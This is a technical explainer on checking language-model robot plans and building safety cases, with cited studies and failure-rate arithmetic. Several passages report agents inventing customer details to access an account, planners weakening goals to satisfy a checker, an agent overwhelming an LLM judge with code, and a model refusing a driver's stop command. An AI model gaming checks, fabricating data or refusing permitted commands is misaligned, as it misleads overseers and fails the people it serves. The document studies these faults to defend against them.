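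Clamping a value to its limit keeps the drone flying, but the result may not be what the user asked for. Suppose the user wants the drone to cross a 40-metre mast at 50 metres, and the altitude limit is 30 metres. Clamping the altitude to 30 metres would satisfy the limit but send the drone into the mast. The corrected plan therefore has to go through every check again, like any other new plan.

Moving a goal raises the same problem. The fleet software that shifts occupied goals may do no harm when it parks a robot one space over, but if it sends a sample to the wrong bench, the sample may sit there unnoticed. The farmer would need to know if a robot stopped his 300-foot row at the edge of the field, because he may have planned the rest of his planting around that length. Automatic correction is reasonable when the user has agreed to a tolerance in advance, such as "any free charging dock",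 but the system should ask the user about any change outside that tolerance.

### What to record

PEACE records the planner's reasoning, the plan, the result of each step and the drone's final state. Ray and Goyal's software also saves every prompt, reply and verdict before it calls the model again. For the hospital robot, a useful log would contain:

- the request word for word, and any answers the nurse gave later
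- every version of the plan and the specification, including the rejected ones
- each check's verdict, with the version of the check, map and object list it used
- every automatic correction, with the values before and after
- the name of anyone who approved, changed or overrode a plan, and when

The nurse needs much less detail. "Blood sample delivered. Robot parked at dock 2 because dock 1 was full" is enough, since it includes the only departure from the request. The hospital should also count repairs, questions and refusals for each check. A sudden rise may mean that a map is out of date or that a check is rejecting good plans.

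### The verifier tax

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how blocking an action affects the rest of a task. They tested software agents that handle airline and shop customers, not robots. Each agent used one of two open-weight models, and the same model served as the verifier, which checked each proposed action against the company's policies. After a rejection, the agent could try again up to three times per turn.

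In one setting, GPT-OSS-20B with shop customers, the verifier blocked 94% of the actions that broke a policy. Yet in most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely:

| Model and customers | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
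| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was rare even without blocking, so the table doesn't support the common reading that blocking eliminated it. The verifier and a separate planning step together made the agents process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

Many of the violations involved invented customer details. In one run without a verifier, a customer didn't want to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. When the verifier blocked an agent, the agent rarely found a proper way to complete the task. In 28 runs, the verifier rejected three attempts in a row for the same reason, and only one of those runs completed its task, so more attempts would probably not have helped.

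After a third rejection, the system accepted the agent's last proposal so that the conversation could continue. A robot should never do this, but these acceptances can't explain most of the unsafe results. In the setting with the 94% figure, about 72 tasks ended in unsafe success, while only 28 runs in the whole study reached a third rejection. The verifier must have missed most of the violations in that setting.

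Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence "Very Low", their lowest grade, because it comes from a single study of one kind of task. Their summary is that enforcement reduces safe success, which is a stronger claim than the original figures support.

Exact checks did much better in a similar airline test. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) added four short programs that read the booking database before each change and reject forbidden changes with a reason. Without these programs, 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures left a wrong booking and no error message. Its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% when they were added, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 also improved in a smaller test, from 61.2% to 71.6%.

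Almost all of the gain came from one program, which was right all 161 times it blocked a cancellation. Another was right in only 5% of its blocks, so it is worth checking the log for false rejections. If one of these programs crashed, the change went ahead, but for a robot about to move, a crashed check should count as a failed one.

### Keeping the harmless part of a request

Some requests mix harmless and harmful parts. RuleGraph tries to do the harmless part and drop the rest. In one example, a user asks a household robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven on with its door open. RuleGraph works as follows:

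1. Before reading the request, it turns general principles, such as never harming anyone, into rules about the objects in the scene.
2. It splits the request into parts and judges each one in context. If parts are dangerous only in combination, it removes the fewest needed to break the combination.
3. It writes a new goal from the remaining parts and checks whether that goal is safe. If no safe goal is left, it refuses before planning starts.
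4. It writes a separate plan for each relevant rule, with up to seven attempts, then combines the plans in pairs until one plan satisfies all the rules. A program checks the preconditions and a language model judges the rules. The judge never sees the planner's reasons, so a persuasive excuse can't influence it.
5. If planning fails, it revises the goal, checks it again and starts over. It gives up if the new goal is unsafe, impossible or the same as before.

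For the oven request, the result is a plan that puts the mitt on the counter and never turns the oven on.

All the systems in the main comparison used GPT-4o. On 97 long requests, most of which combined safe and harmful parts, RuleGraph carried out none of the harmful parts and handled 83.5% of requests correctly. RoboGuard and SafePlan handled 16% to 20% correctly and let through 9.3% and 5.2% of the attacks, respectively. Their low scores are partly a result of the test, because neither system can accept only part of a request. RuleGraph also blocked all 70 purely harmful requests and completed all 40 safe ones. Giving a single planner all the rules at once lowered correct handling of the long requests from 83.5% to 67.0%, so planning for each rule separately seems to help. Zero failures in 97 requests is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%, and RuleGraph's developers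 wrote those requests themselves.

RuleGraph drops any rule that would make a legitimate part of the request impossible, which would be a concern in a hospital. When a bed blocks the main corridor, taking blood to the laboratory is still a legitimate request, but Rule 1 makes it impossible. A filter like this could remove Rule 1 just when the robot needs it, so it would have to be prevented from removing the hospital's own rules.

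Doing part of a request is faithful if the person would still want that part without the rest. The oven mitt passes this test, but delivering only one of two samples that the laboratory has to compare may not, since one alone could be useless. If a robot may remove the old battery from a ward alarm but may not fit the new one, it should leave the old one in, because a half-finished job would be worse than none. It should also refuse the whole request when the harmless-looking part helps with the harmful one, such as fetching a knife for someone who has just threatened a patient. When the system can't tell whether to do part of a request, it should ask before doing anything, and in every case it should tell the user which part it left out.

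### Planners that learn to satisfy the checker

Every repair loop rewards the planner for passing the checks, and training does this much more strongly. In an example of what can go wrong, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to turn English descriptions into PDDL planning problems, rewarding it only for whether a classical planner could solve the result.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Solvable | Solvable and faithful to the description | Share of solvable problems that were unfaithful |
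|---|---|---|---|
| prompted, no training | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| trained on solvability alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| trained with their full method | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

Training on solvability alone produced more problems that the classical planner could solve, but fewer that matched the description. The most common fault was a weakened goal. In the hospital example, the goal could leave out the return to the dock because the errand is easier to plan without it. The full method, which adds a trained judge and an editor that repairs failures, largely avoided weakened goals. Its feedback also came only from the classical planner, so it is not obvious why it worked so well. The tests used standard planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, and no real robots.

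The model could weaken the goal because it wrote the goal. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes a safer setup, where the training reward is the result of checking the finished plan with VAL. If a planner can't edit the goal, it has no way to make it easier, but it can still exploit anything the action descriptions leave out.

Agents can also exploit language-model judges. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, describes an agent that learned during training to put increasingly complex code into its actions. The code overwhelmed the judge, which accepted wrong answers until the developers added a check on style. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models trained on reasoning tasks also found answers that satisfied the verifier without doing the intended reasoning.

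A hospital can look for signs that the planner is adapting to the checker by keeping one check out of the loop, so that the planner never receives the errors it reports or trains on its results. Ray and Goyal did something similar with 15 programming tasks. All 15 of Qwen's first answers passed the test that the repair loop could use, but one failed the hidden tests. If the robot's plans pass the visible checks more often over time but do no better on the hidden check, the planner is probably adapting.

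## Building the safety case from the results

If Plan A passes every check at 10:20, the hospital has evidence only about that plan on that morning. It would need results from many plans to measure how often the checks pass a bad one. The safety case therefore needs two arguments. The first, the standing case, is that the checks are good enough for this robot and this building. People write it before the robot starts work and revise it when something changes. The second, the plan record, is that a particular plan may start now. A program writes it in seconds, and it applies only to that errand.

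Bensalem and colleagues make a similar distinction in terms of probability. A check gives a definite yes or no about each plan, but some of its answers are wrong, so a claim about the check itself has to be a probability over all the plans it will evaluate. Each argument also depends on the other. Records are needed to show after an accident that the checks ran on the plan the robot followed, but they show only that a program printed "pass" unless a standing case gives reason to trust that result.

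The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, and the offshore oil and rail industries followed after accidents of their own, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Under this approach, the regulator sets goals and the company has to argue that it meets them.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines six main elements:

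| Element | What it contains | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | a claim, as a full sentence | Accepted plans obey Rules 1 and 2. |
| Strategy | how smaller claims support a larger one | argument over each check |
| Solution | a reference to evidence | review of 300 accepted plans |
| Context | the setting, or a definition | the map of 1 December |
| Assumption | a statement that the argument relies on without evidence | The map labels the corridors correctly. |
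| Justification | the reason for a claim or strategy | The infection-control team chose this limit. |

In a safety case diagram, arrows show which elements support a claim and which give its context. Structured text can present the same content. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) includes a diagram beside its written version.

The arrows must not form a loop, because a loop means the argument is circular. For example, an engineer might trust the map because the robot's deliveries succeed, and expect the deliveries to succeed because the plans passed a check against the map. Drawing the argument makes this problem easy to see.

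Version 3 of the standard added notation for objections. A claim or a piece of evidence can challenge any part of the argument, and a cross marks the parts that the challenge defeats. For example, if the map has the labels of the two corridors swapped, the checker's report on Plan A is still accurate, because Plan A avoids the place that the map calls the isolation corridor. But the report doesn't support the claim about the real corridor, so the challenge belongs on the link between the two.

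An assurance claim point, drawn as a small square on a link, refers the reader to a separate argument for trusting that link. This is a convenient way to connect a plan record to the standing case. The working group points out that using this notation does not make an argument true.

### The standing case

Here is a standing safety case for the hospital robot, with invented test results. "Evidence" is the equivalent of solutions in GSN, and "defeated by" lists findings that would invalidate a claim.

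```
G0  The robot is acceptably safe for carrying samples in this hospital
    Context:   robot software 4.2, planner version 7, map and rule
               book of 1 December
    Strategy:  argue over plans, perception, movement and stopping

  G1  At least 94% of accepted plans are well formed, feasible,
      permitted and faithful to the request
      Strategy:    argue over each check and add up the failure rates
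      Assumption:  future errands resemble the test errands

    G1.1  The robot's software can read every accepted plan
          Evidence:     proof that the validator accepts only plans
                        that match the schema
          Assumption:   the schema matches the installed software
          Defeated by:  an accepted plan that the robot can't load

    G1.2  At least 98% of accepted plans are feasible
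          Evidence:     trial runs of 150 accepted plans, all completed
          Assumption:   obstacles are no more common than in the trials
          Defeated by:  a trial in which the robot gets stuck

    G1.3  At least 99% of accepted plans obey the hospital's rules
          Evidence:     expert review of 300 accepted plans, with no
                        violations
          Assumption:   the rule book covers the hazards of carrying
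                        samples
          Defeated by:  a wrong corridor label, or a missing rule

    G1.4  At least 97% of accepted plans do what the person asked
          Evidence:     confirmation of 100 deliveries by the people
                        who requested them
          Assumption:   those people would notice a mistake
          Defeated by:  a confirmed delivery that later proves wrong

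  G2  The robot's picture of its surroundings is accurate enough
      [not developed]
  G3  The robot moves and grips as its commands require
      [not developed]
  G4  The emergency stop halts the robot in time
      [not developed]
```

In GSN, a hollow diamond marks an undeveloped branch. This case still has three undeveloped branches, so it doesn't establish G0.

Even G1 is weaker than it may look. If up to 6% of accepted plans could be bad, a robot that runs 40 errands a day might follow two or three bad plans daily. Many of these would do little harm, because a robot usually stops when its way is blocked. But the hospital shouldn't let the robot work unattended on this evidence. It could collect more evidence or narrow the top claim, for example to errands where a technician scans every tube on arrival.

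### The record for one plan

The record for Plan A reuses an earlier example, in which the main corridor closes for cleaning at 10:30 and the robot must leave the dock before 10:26.

```
P0  Plan A may start before 10:26 on 3 December
    Context:   request 118 in the nurse's words; standing case version 3

  P1  Plan A is well formed
      Evidence:     validator's report on the exact text of the plan
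      Confidence:   G1.1
      Assumption:   no program edits the plan after the check
      Defeated by:  any change to the text

  P2  The robot can carry out each step
      Evidence:     trace of seven states; map search at 10:20
      Confidence:   G1.2
      Assumption:   the corridor is still as the camera saw it at 10:20
      Defeated by:  a blocked corridor, or a start after 10:26

  P3  Plan A obeys Rules 1 and 2
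      Evidence:     results of both formulas on the trace
      Confidence:   G1.3
      Assumption:   the robot's tray is empty when it sets off
      Defeated by:  a change of route

  P4  Plan A does what the nurse asked
      Evidence:     match between the request and the steps; tube
                    number from the nurse
      Confidence:   G1.4
      Assumption:   the tube carries the right label
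      Defeated by:  a different number when the robot scans the tube
```

The "confidence" lines serve as assurance claim points. If Plan A broke Rule 1, for example, an investigator could use them to find which part of the standing case to read.

The robot can check for most of these defeaters itself. It can check the plan's text for changes before each step, scan the tube at pickup and block a late start. It can't detect that a tube has the wrong patient's label, so the assumption that the label is correct needs support from the ward's labelling procedure.

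### Claims that need other evidence

A passed check supports a claim about the plan. The hospital mostly cares about what the robot does, and each step from one to the other needs evidence that no plan check can supply:

| Claim about the errand | What a passed check adds | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stays out of the isolation corridor. | The planned route avoids it. | tests of how accurately the robot knows its position |
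| The robot delivers the right tube. | The plan names the right tube. | barcode scans, and an audit of labels |
| The tube arrives undamaged. | The robot can hold the tube, according to its model. | grip tests with real tubes, including wet ones |
| The robot doesn't run into people. | nothing about people who appear later | tests of its sensors and its stopping distance |
| The emergency stop works. | nothing | tests of the button, wiring and brakes, at full speed and load |

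The emergency stop should work whatever the planner has written, so the evidence for it shouldn't refer to the planner. That evidence is therefore among the most likely in the safety case to remain valid when the planner changes.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which sets out a framework for judging robots of this kind, has a longer list of sub-claims that includes cybersecurity, recovery, and monitoring once the robot is at work. The paper also warns against pooling evidence without checking whether the pieces depend on each other or share a cause of failure. The hospital's map is one such shared cause.

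### Adding up the failure rates

The 94% in G1 comes from simple addition. Rules, feasibility and intent hold with probabilities of at least 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, so they fail at most 1%, 2% and 3% of the time. In the worst case, no two of these failures ever fall on the same plan, and the rates add up to 6%. The general formula, which Bensalem and colleagues use for their three layers, is:

`P(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2`

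For the hospital, this gives 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 − 2 = 0.94. The bound holds however the failures depend on each other. If they were independent, the answer would be 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.941, which is only slightly higher. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 0.97. The syntax check does not change the total because G1.1 rests on a proof, although the proof's assumptions can still fail.

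Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a care-home robot, with illustrative probabilities of 0.95 for the request and policies, 0.90 for the surroundings and 0.92 for movement, which give a bound of 0.77. If worn sensors cut the probability for the surroundings to 0.75, the bound drops to 0.62. Raising the other two to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73, so improving the stronger checks can't make up for a weak one.

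The exact probability that all the layers hold is the probability for the first layer multiplied by the probability that each later layer holds given that the earlier ones did. With assumed values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, this gives 0.857. The later layers may do better on plans that have already passed a check, but this has to be measured, and these conditional rates are hard to measure.

Another of the paper's formulas is best avoided. It raises the bound by adding the rates at which pairs of layers fail together, but it leaves out a term for runs in which all three layers fail, so it can only overestimate. In the care-home example, it gives a "lower bound" of 0.830, which is above the paper's exact value of 0.826 under the same assumptions.

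### Two checks for the same error

Dependence between checks matters much more when one backs up another, as when two models interpret the same request. Two intent checks that each miss 10% of the plans that fetch the wrong sample will together miss 1% of them if their misses are independent, and up to 10% if they tend to miss the same plans.

Overlap between failures therefore helps in the calculation where every property has to hold, because fewer plans fail, but hurts in the calculation where one check has to catch what another misses. A safety case that assumes independence throughout will look reasonable in the first calculation but may be wrong by a factor of ten in the second.

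The hospital can measure how often both checks miss the same errors by running 200 deliberately wrong plans through both and counting the ones that neither catches. If each check misses 20 plans and both miss 14, the combined miss rate is 7%. The safety case should use that figure instead of the 1% that would apply if the checks missed plans independently.

Checks built on the same language model are likely to miss some of the same errors, and Kim and colleagues' comparison of exam answers suggests that switching providers helps only a little. Bensalem and colleagues list several things that could make such checks fail together, including a malicious prompt or a request unlike anything the model was trained on. They suggest basing one layer on something other than a language model, such as a physical model of how the robot moves.

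Shared labels can have the same effect as a shared model. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) studied 456 recorded runs of a telephone company's customer-service agent and trained a monitor on the benchmark's pass and fail scores. The monitor flagged 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark had failed, compared with about 93 expected by chance. Despite this agreement, it flagged none of the 30 runs in which the agent restored a customer's line after reading that the contract had ended. The benchmark didn't test for this, so the monitor never learned to flag it. Huang advises counting two sources with the same labels as one piece of evidence.

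### Good plans that the checks block

Extra checks also block more good plans. Four independent checks that each wrongly reject 3% of good plans will together block about 11.5% of them (1 − 0.97⁴). If the checks aren't independent, the figure could range from 3%, when they all reject the same plans, to 12%, when no two reject the same plan. With 40 good plans a day, one per errand, a rate of 11.5% means that four or five need a person's attention.

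In a hospital, this can be a safety problem as well as a nuisance. Habli and colleagues report that intensive care nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before they give a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may tell them to give it immediately and have the prescription written later. A system that requires the electronic prescription first would block care that staff consider correct.

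A standing case should therefore set a limit on each kind of error. Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite that looks for wildfires. One of its safety requirements is to identify 95% of the active fires its instrument picks up in the area. Another is to raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month, because a fire crew sent to a false alarm can't fight a real fire. For the hospital robot, an equivalent requirement might limit how many urgent samples arrive late each month because of a false rejection.

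### How many trials are enough

The test results in the standing case contain no failures at all, yet they support only 97% to 99%. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

For 100 trials this gives 2.95%, which is why SafeGate's clean record on 100 unsafe commands, in the tests by Obi and colleagues, is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%. Ruling out lower rates quickly becomes expensive:

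| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 3% | 99 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At 40 errands a day, the trials in the last row would take about two and a half months. A single failure would also increase the number of trials needed. With one failure in 150 trials, the limit for feasibility would rise from 2% to about 3%, and the results would no longer support G1.2.

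Trials count in full only if they are independent. Huang's 456 runs consisted of 114 tasks with four attempts each, and attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. For a rule that the agent never broke, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 0.7% if all 456 runs are treated as independent, but 2.6% if only the 114 tasks are counted. Similarly, 300 deliveries of the same kind of sample from Ward 3 provide little evidence about Ward 6.

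Combining claims also lowers confidence. Huang shows that the chances of error in the separate limits add up, as the failure rates do. The limits for feasibility, rules and intent each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined 94% holds with only 85% confidence.

The hospital could avoid much of this by checking each errand for feasibility, rules and intent together. If it runs 299 errands this way and finds no faults, the combined failure rate is below 1% at 95% confidence, without adding up separate results. The invented case needed 550 trials to reach 94% because each trial tested only one property.

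Testing with deliberately faulty plans can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose that at most 5% of the planner's plans break a rule before checking, and that the rule check stops all 299 test plans containing planted violations. The check then misses at most 1% of violations, so at most 0.05% of all plans, or 1 in 2,000, break a rule and still pass. As with any invented test, the planted violations have to resemble the ones the planner really produces.

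### Recent safety arguments for robots and language models

Much of the work in a safety case goes into producing evidence and keeping it current. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work. An engineer fills in a template for each requirement, such as "when the power supply is off, the voltage set point shall be 0". A program turns the template into a formal condition, and a model checker or theorem prover tests it against a model of the robot's software. The result goes directly into the safety case.

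The method was tested on four small examples, including a mail-delivery robot and a robot that unscrews laptop screens. For the largest example, the automated steps other than verification took less than 0.7 seconds. Filling in a template took 5 to 10 minutes per requirement. Writing the formal condition by hand would take 3 to 10 minutes, so an expert saves little time at first. The time savings come when the software later changes, because the program can repeat the work unaided. The method covers control software, not plans from a language model, but similar templates could suit a hospital's standing rules.

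Huang's main contribution is a ledger that sorts requirements into three groups: established, addressed but not established, and unaddressed. Of 20 rules taken from the telephone company's policy, seven count as established on the recorded runs because the agent had chances to break them and never did. The agent broke each of the other 13 at least once. The overall risk of breaking the policy in real use is unaddressed because no method in the study measured it.

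The ledger also separates evidence about different systems. A gate that refuses to restore a line after the contract has ended would have stopped all 30 violations of that rule. Compliance with the rule is then guaranteed, but only for the system with the gate. Nobody ran the agent past those refusals, so there is no evidence of how well it follows the other 19 rules in that system. The same caution applies if the hospital adds a rule check halfway through its trials, since the planner may behave differently once a check starts rejecting its plans.

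An "established" rule can still mean very little. In one run, the agent obeyed the rule to check a customer's data usage before a top-up, told the customer that there was plenty left, and then sold them more anyway. No method found a fault in 49 of the runs, but Huang declines to call them compliant because each method checks only for its own kind of fault.

Habli and colleagues' BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded", describes how the parts of a whole safety case fit together. It has linked modules for ethics, the system in its setting, and the AI models inside the system, with separate modules for purpose-built and general-purpose models. The plan checks in this example would belong in the system module. They point out that a monitor around an AI component can reduce how much the case has to prove about the component itself. This helps a hospital, which cannot inspect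 how a commercial language model was trained. The paper offers patterns and examples from many fields, but not a complete case for any one product.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) may contain the closest thing to a safety case for a language model that controls a machine. Its argument concerns Talk2Drive, an open-source research system that turns a driver's spoken commands into vehicle commands. The argument is written in GSN. It uses delayed steering as its example hazard and considers two causes, a slow model and a model whose behaviour doesn't match what people need from it.

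Feakins and colleagues then tested four models on 30 spoken commands each, without a moving car. The slowest command took 105 seconds. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it couldn't assist with that request, which is a warning for any safety case that treats refusing as the safe option. The models are old, and the test was meant to show that such failures can happen, not how often. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that several branches of the argument are unfinished, including how a safety monitor would work.

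None of these works is a safety case for a deployed robot that plans with a language model, and it is unclear whether anyone has published one. Manufacturers may well have written safety cases that they keep private or show only to regulators.

### Paperwork and confirmation bias

Safety cases have had serious critics for years. One complaint, as Habli and colleagues summarise it, is that a safety case can degenerate into a bureaucratic exercise that does little to improve safety. The best-known source of this complaint is Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

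Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control system whose safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of such a case have to find the argument before they can judge it, and some comment only on the presentation.

Habli and colleagues reply that a safety case is a way of thinking about risk, and that the document is only its written form. That is fair, but it doesn't reduce the work for a reviewer who has 500 pages to read. Yu and colleagues tried using language models as reviewers. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 did best of the four models and found some real problems. But the models sometimes reported problems that didn't exist or gave advice too general to use, so people still had to correct the reviews.

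Confirmation bias is a deeper problem, since the people who write a safety case are trying to show that the system is safe. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for reforming these cases, accepts that this worry is natural and adds that outside reviewers tend to arrive when most of the case already exists. It recommends looking for defeaters systematically from the start and recording each one with its answer. It also proposes a countercase, a full argument that the system is not safe.

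Few published safety cases seem to include defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that a search of publications from 2004 to 2024 often found partial cases with none. Some authors may have removed defeaters when shortening a case to fit a paper, so this is weaker evidence about cases in industry.

Someone outside the project could build a countercase for the hospital robot in about a week. They might swap the labels on two tubes, park a bed in the main corridor after the robot has set off, or ask for "the blood" when the ward holds two samples. Every trick that works becomes a defeater that the existing safety case has to address.

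Critics, including Leveson (2011), also object that there is little robust evidence that regulating through safety cases works. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede this, saying that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. The hospital can at least keep its own case short and judge it by results, such as whether it predicted the faults that later occurred.

### When evidence lapses

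A safety case describes a system as it was on the day of the tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies the lessons of older industries to advanced AI, counts work throughout a system's life among the defining features of a safety case. For the hospital robot, different changes affect different parts of the case:

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
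| new language model or prompt for the planner | measured rates for feasibility, rules and intent | proof about the validator; tests of the rule formulas |
| new language model in a check | that check's error rates, and its overlap with other checks | results of the exact checks |
| new or changed rule | reviews of plans under the old rule; the search for conflicts between rules | syntax and motion tests |
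| new wing, or a corridor with a new use | map, route trials, and every rule that names a place | grip tests |
| new gripper, wheels or sensors | tests of movement, perception and stopping | tests of how the system reads requests |
| new kinds of request | measured rate for intent, and probably the others | emergency-stop tests |

Changing the planner (first row) calls the 99% in G1.3 into question because that figure describes the mixture of plans that the old planner produced. An exact rule check gives the same verdict on Plan D whoever wrote it, but a new planner may make mistakes that the formulas don't cover. Bensalem and colleagues draw the same conclusion for their layers. When the model changes, the structure of the argument carries over, but someone has to estimate the probabilities again from fresh runs.

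Huang treats the model, its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions and the surroundings as parts of one deployment, and notes that changing any of them may change how the agent behaves. A hosted model is therefore risky if its provider can update it without notice. The contract should fix the model version, and the robot should not start if that version differs from the one in the current safety case.

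People also forget to rerun tests. In the older practice that Yan and colleagues describe, the safety case only cites a verification result, and nothing repeats the verification when the software changes, so the claim ends up relying on outdated evidence. A simple precaution is to store each piece of evidence with the versions it depends on. A program can then list everything that a proposed change would invalidate.

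Some evidence stops being valid even though nobody has changed anything. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says that a safety case should state which observations, as well as which changes, call for new tests or tighter limits. If the laboratory reports ten wrong tubes in 100 deliveries, G1.4 has failed, regardless of the trial results. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* recommends learning from near-misses too, and retesting for each robot body, because a result for one gripper may not hold for another.

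Repeating every trial after each update would make updates slow. A faster first step is to give the new planner several hundred old requests from the log and run all the checks on its plans while the robot stays at its dock. This shows whether the new planner breaks more rules or misreads more requests than the old one, but physical trials are still needed to show whether the robot completes the errands. Until those trials are done, the hospital can keep the old version running or have a nurse approve each plan.
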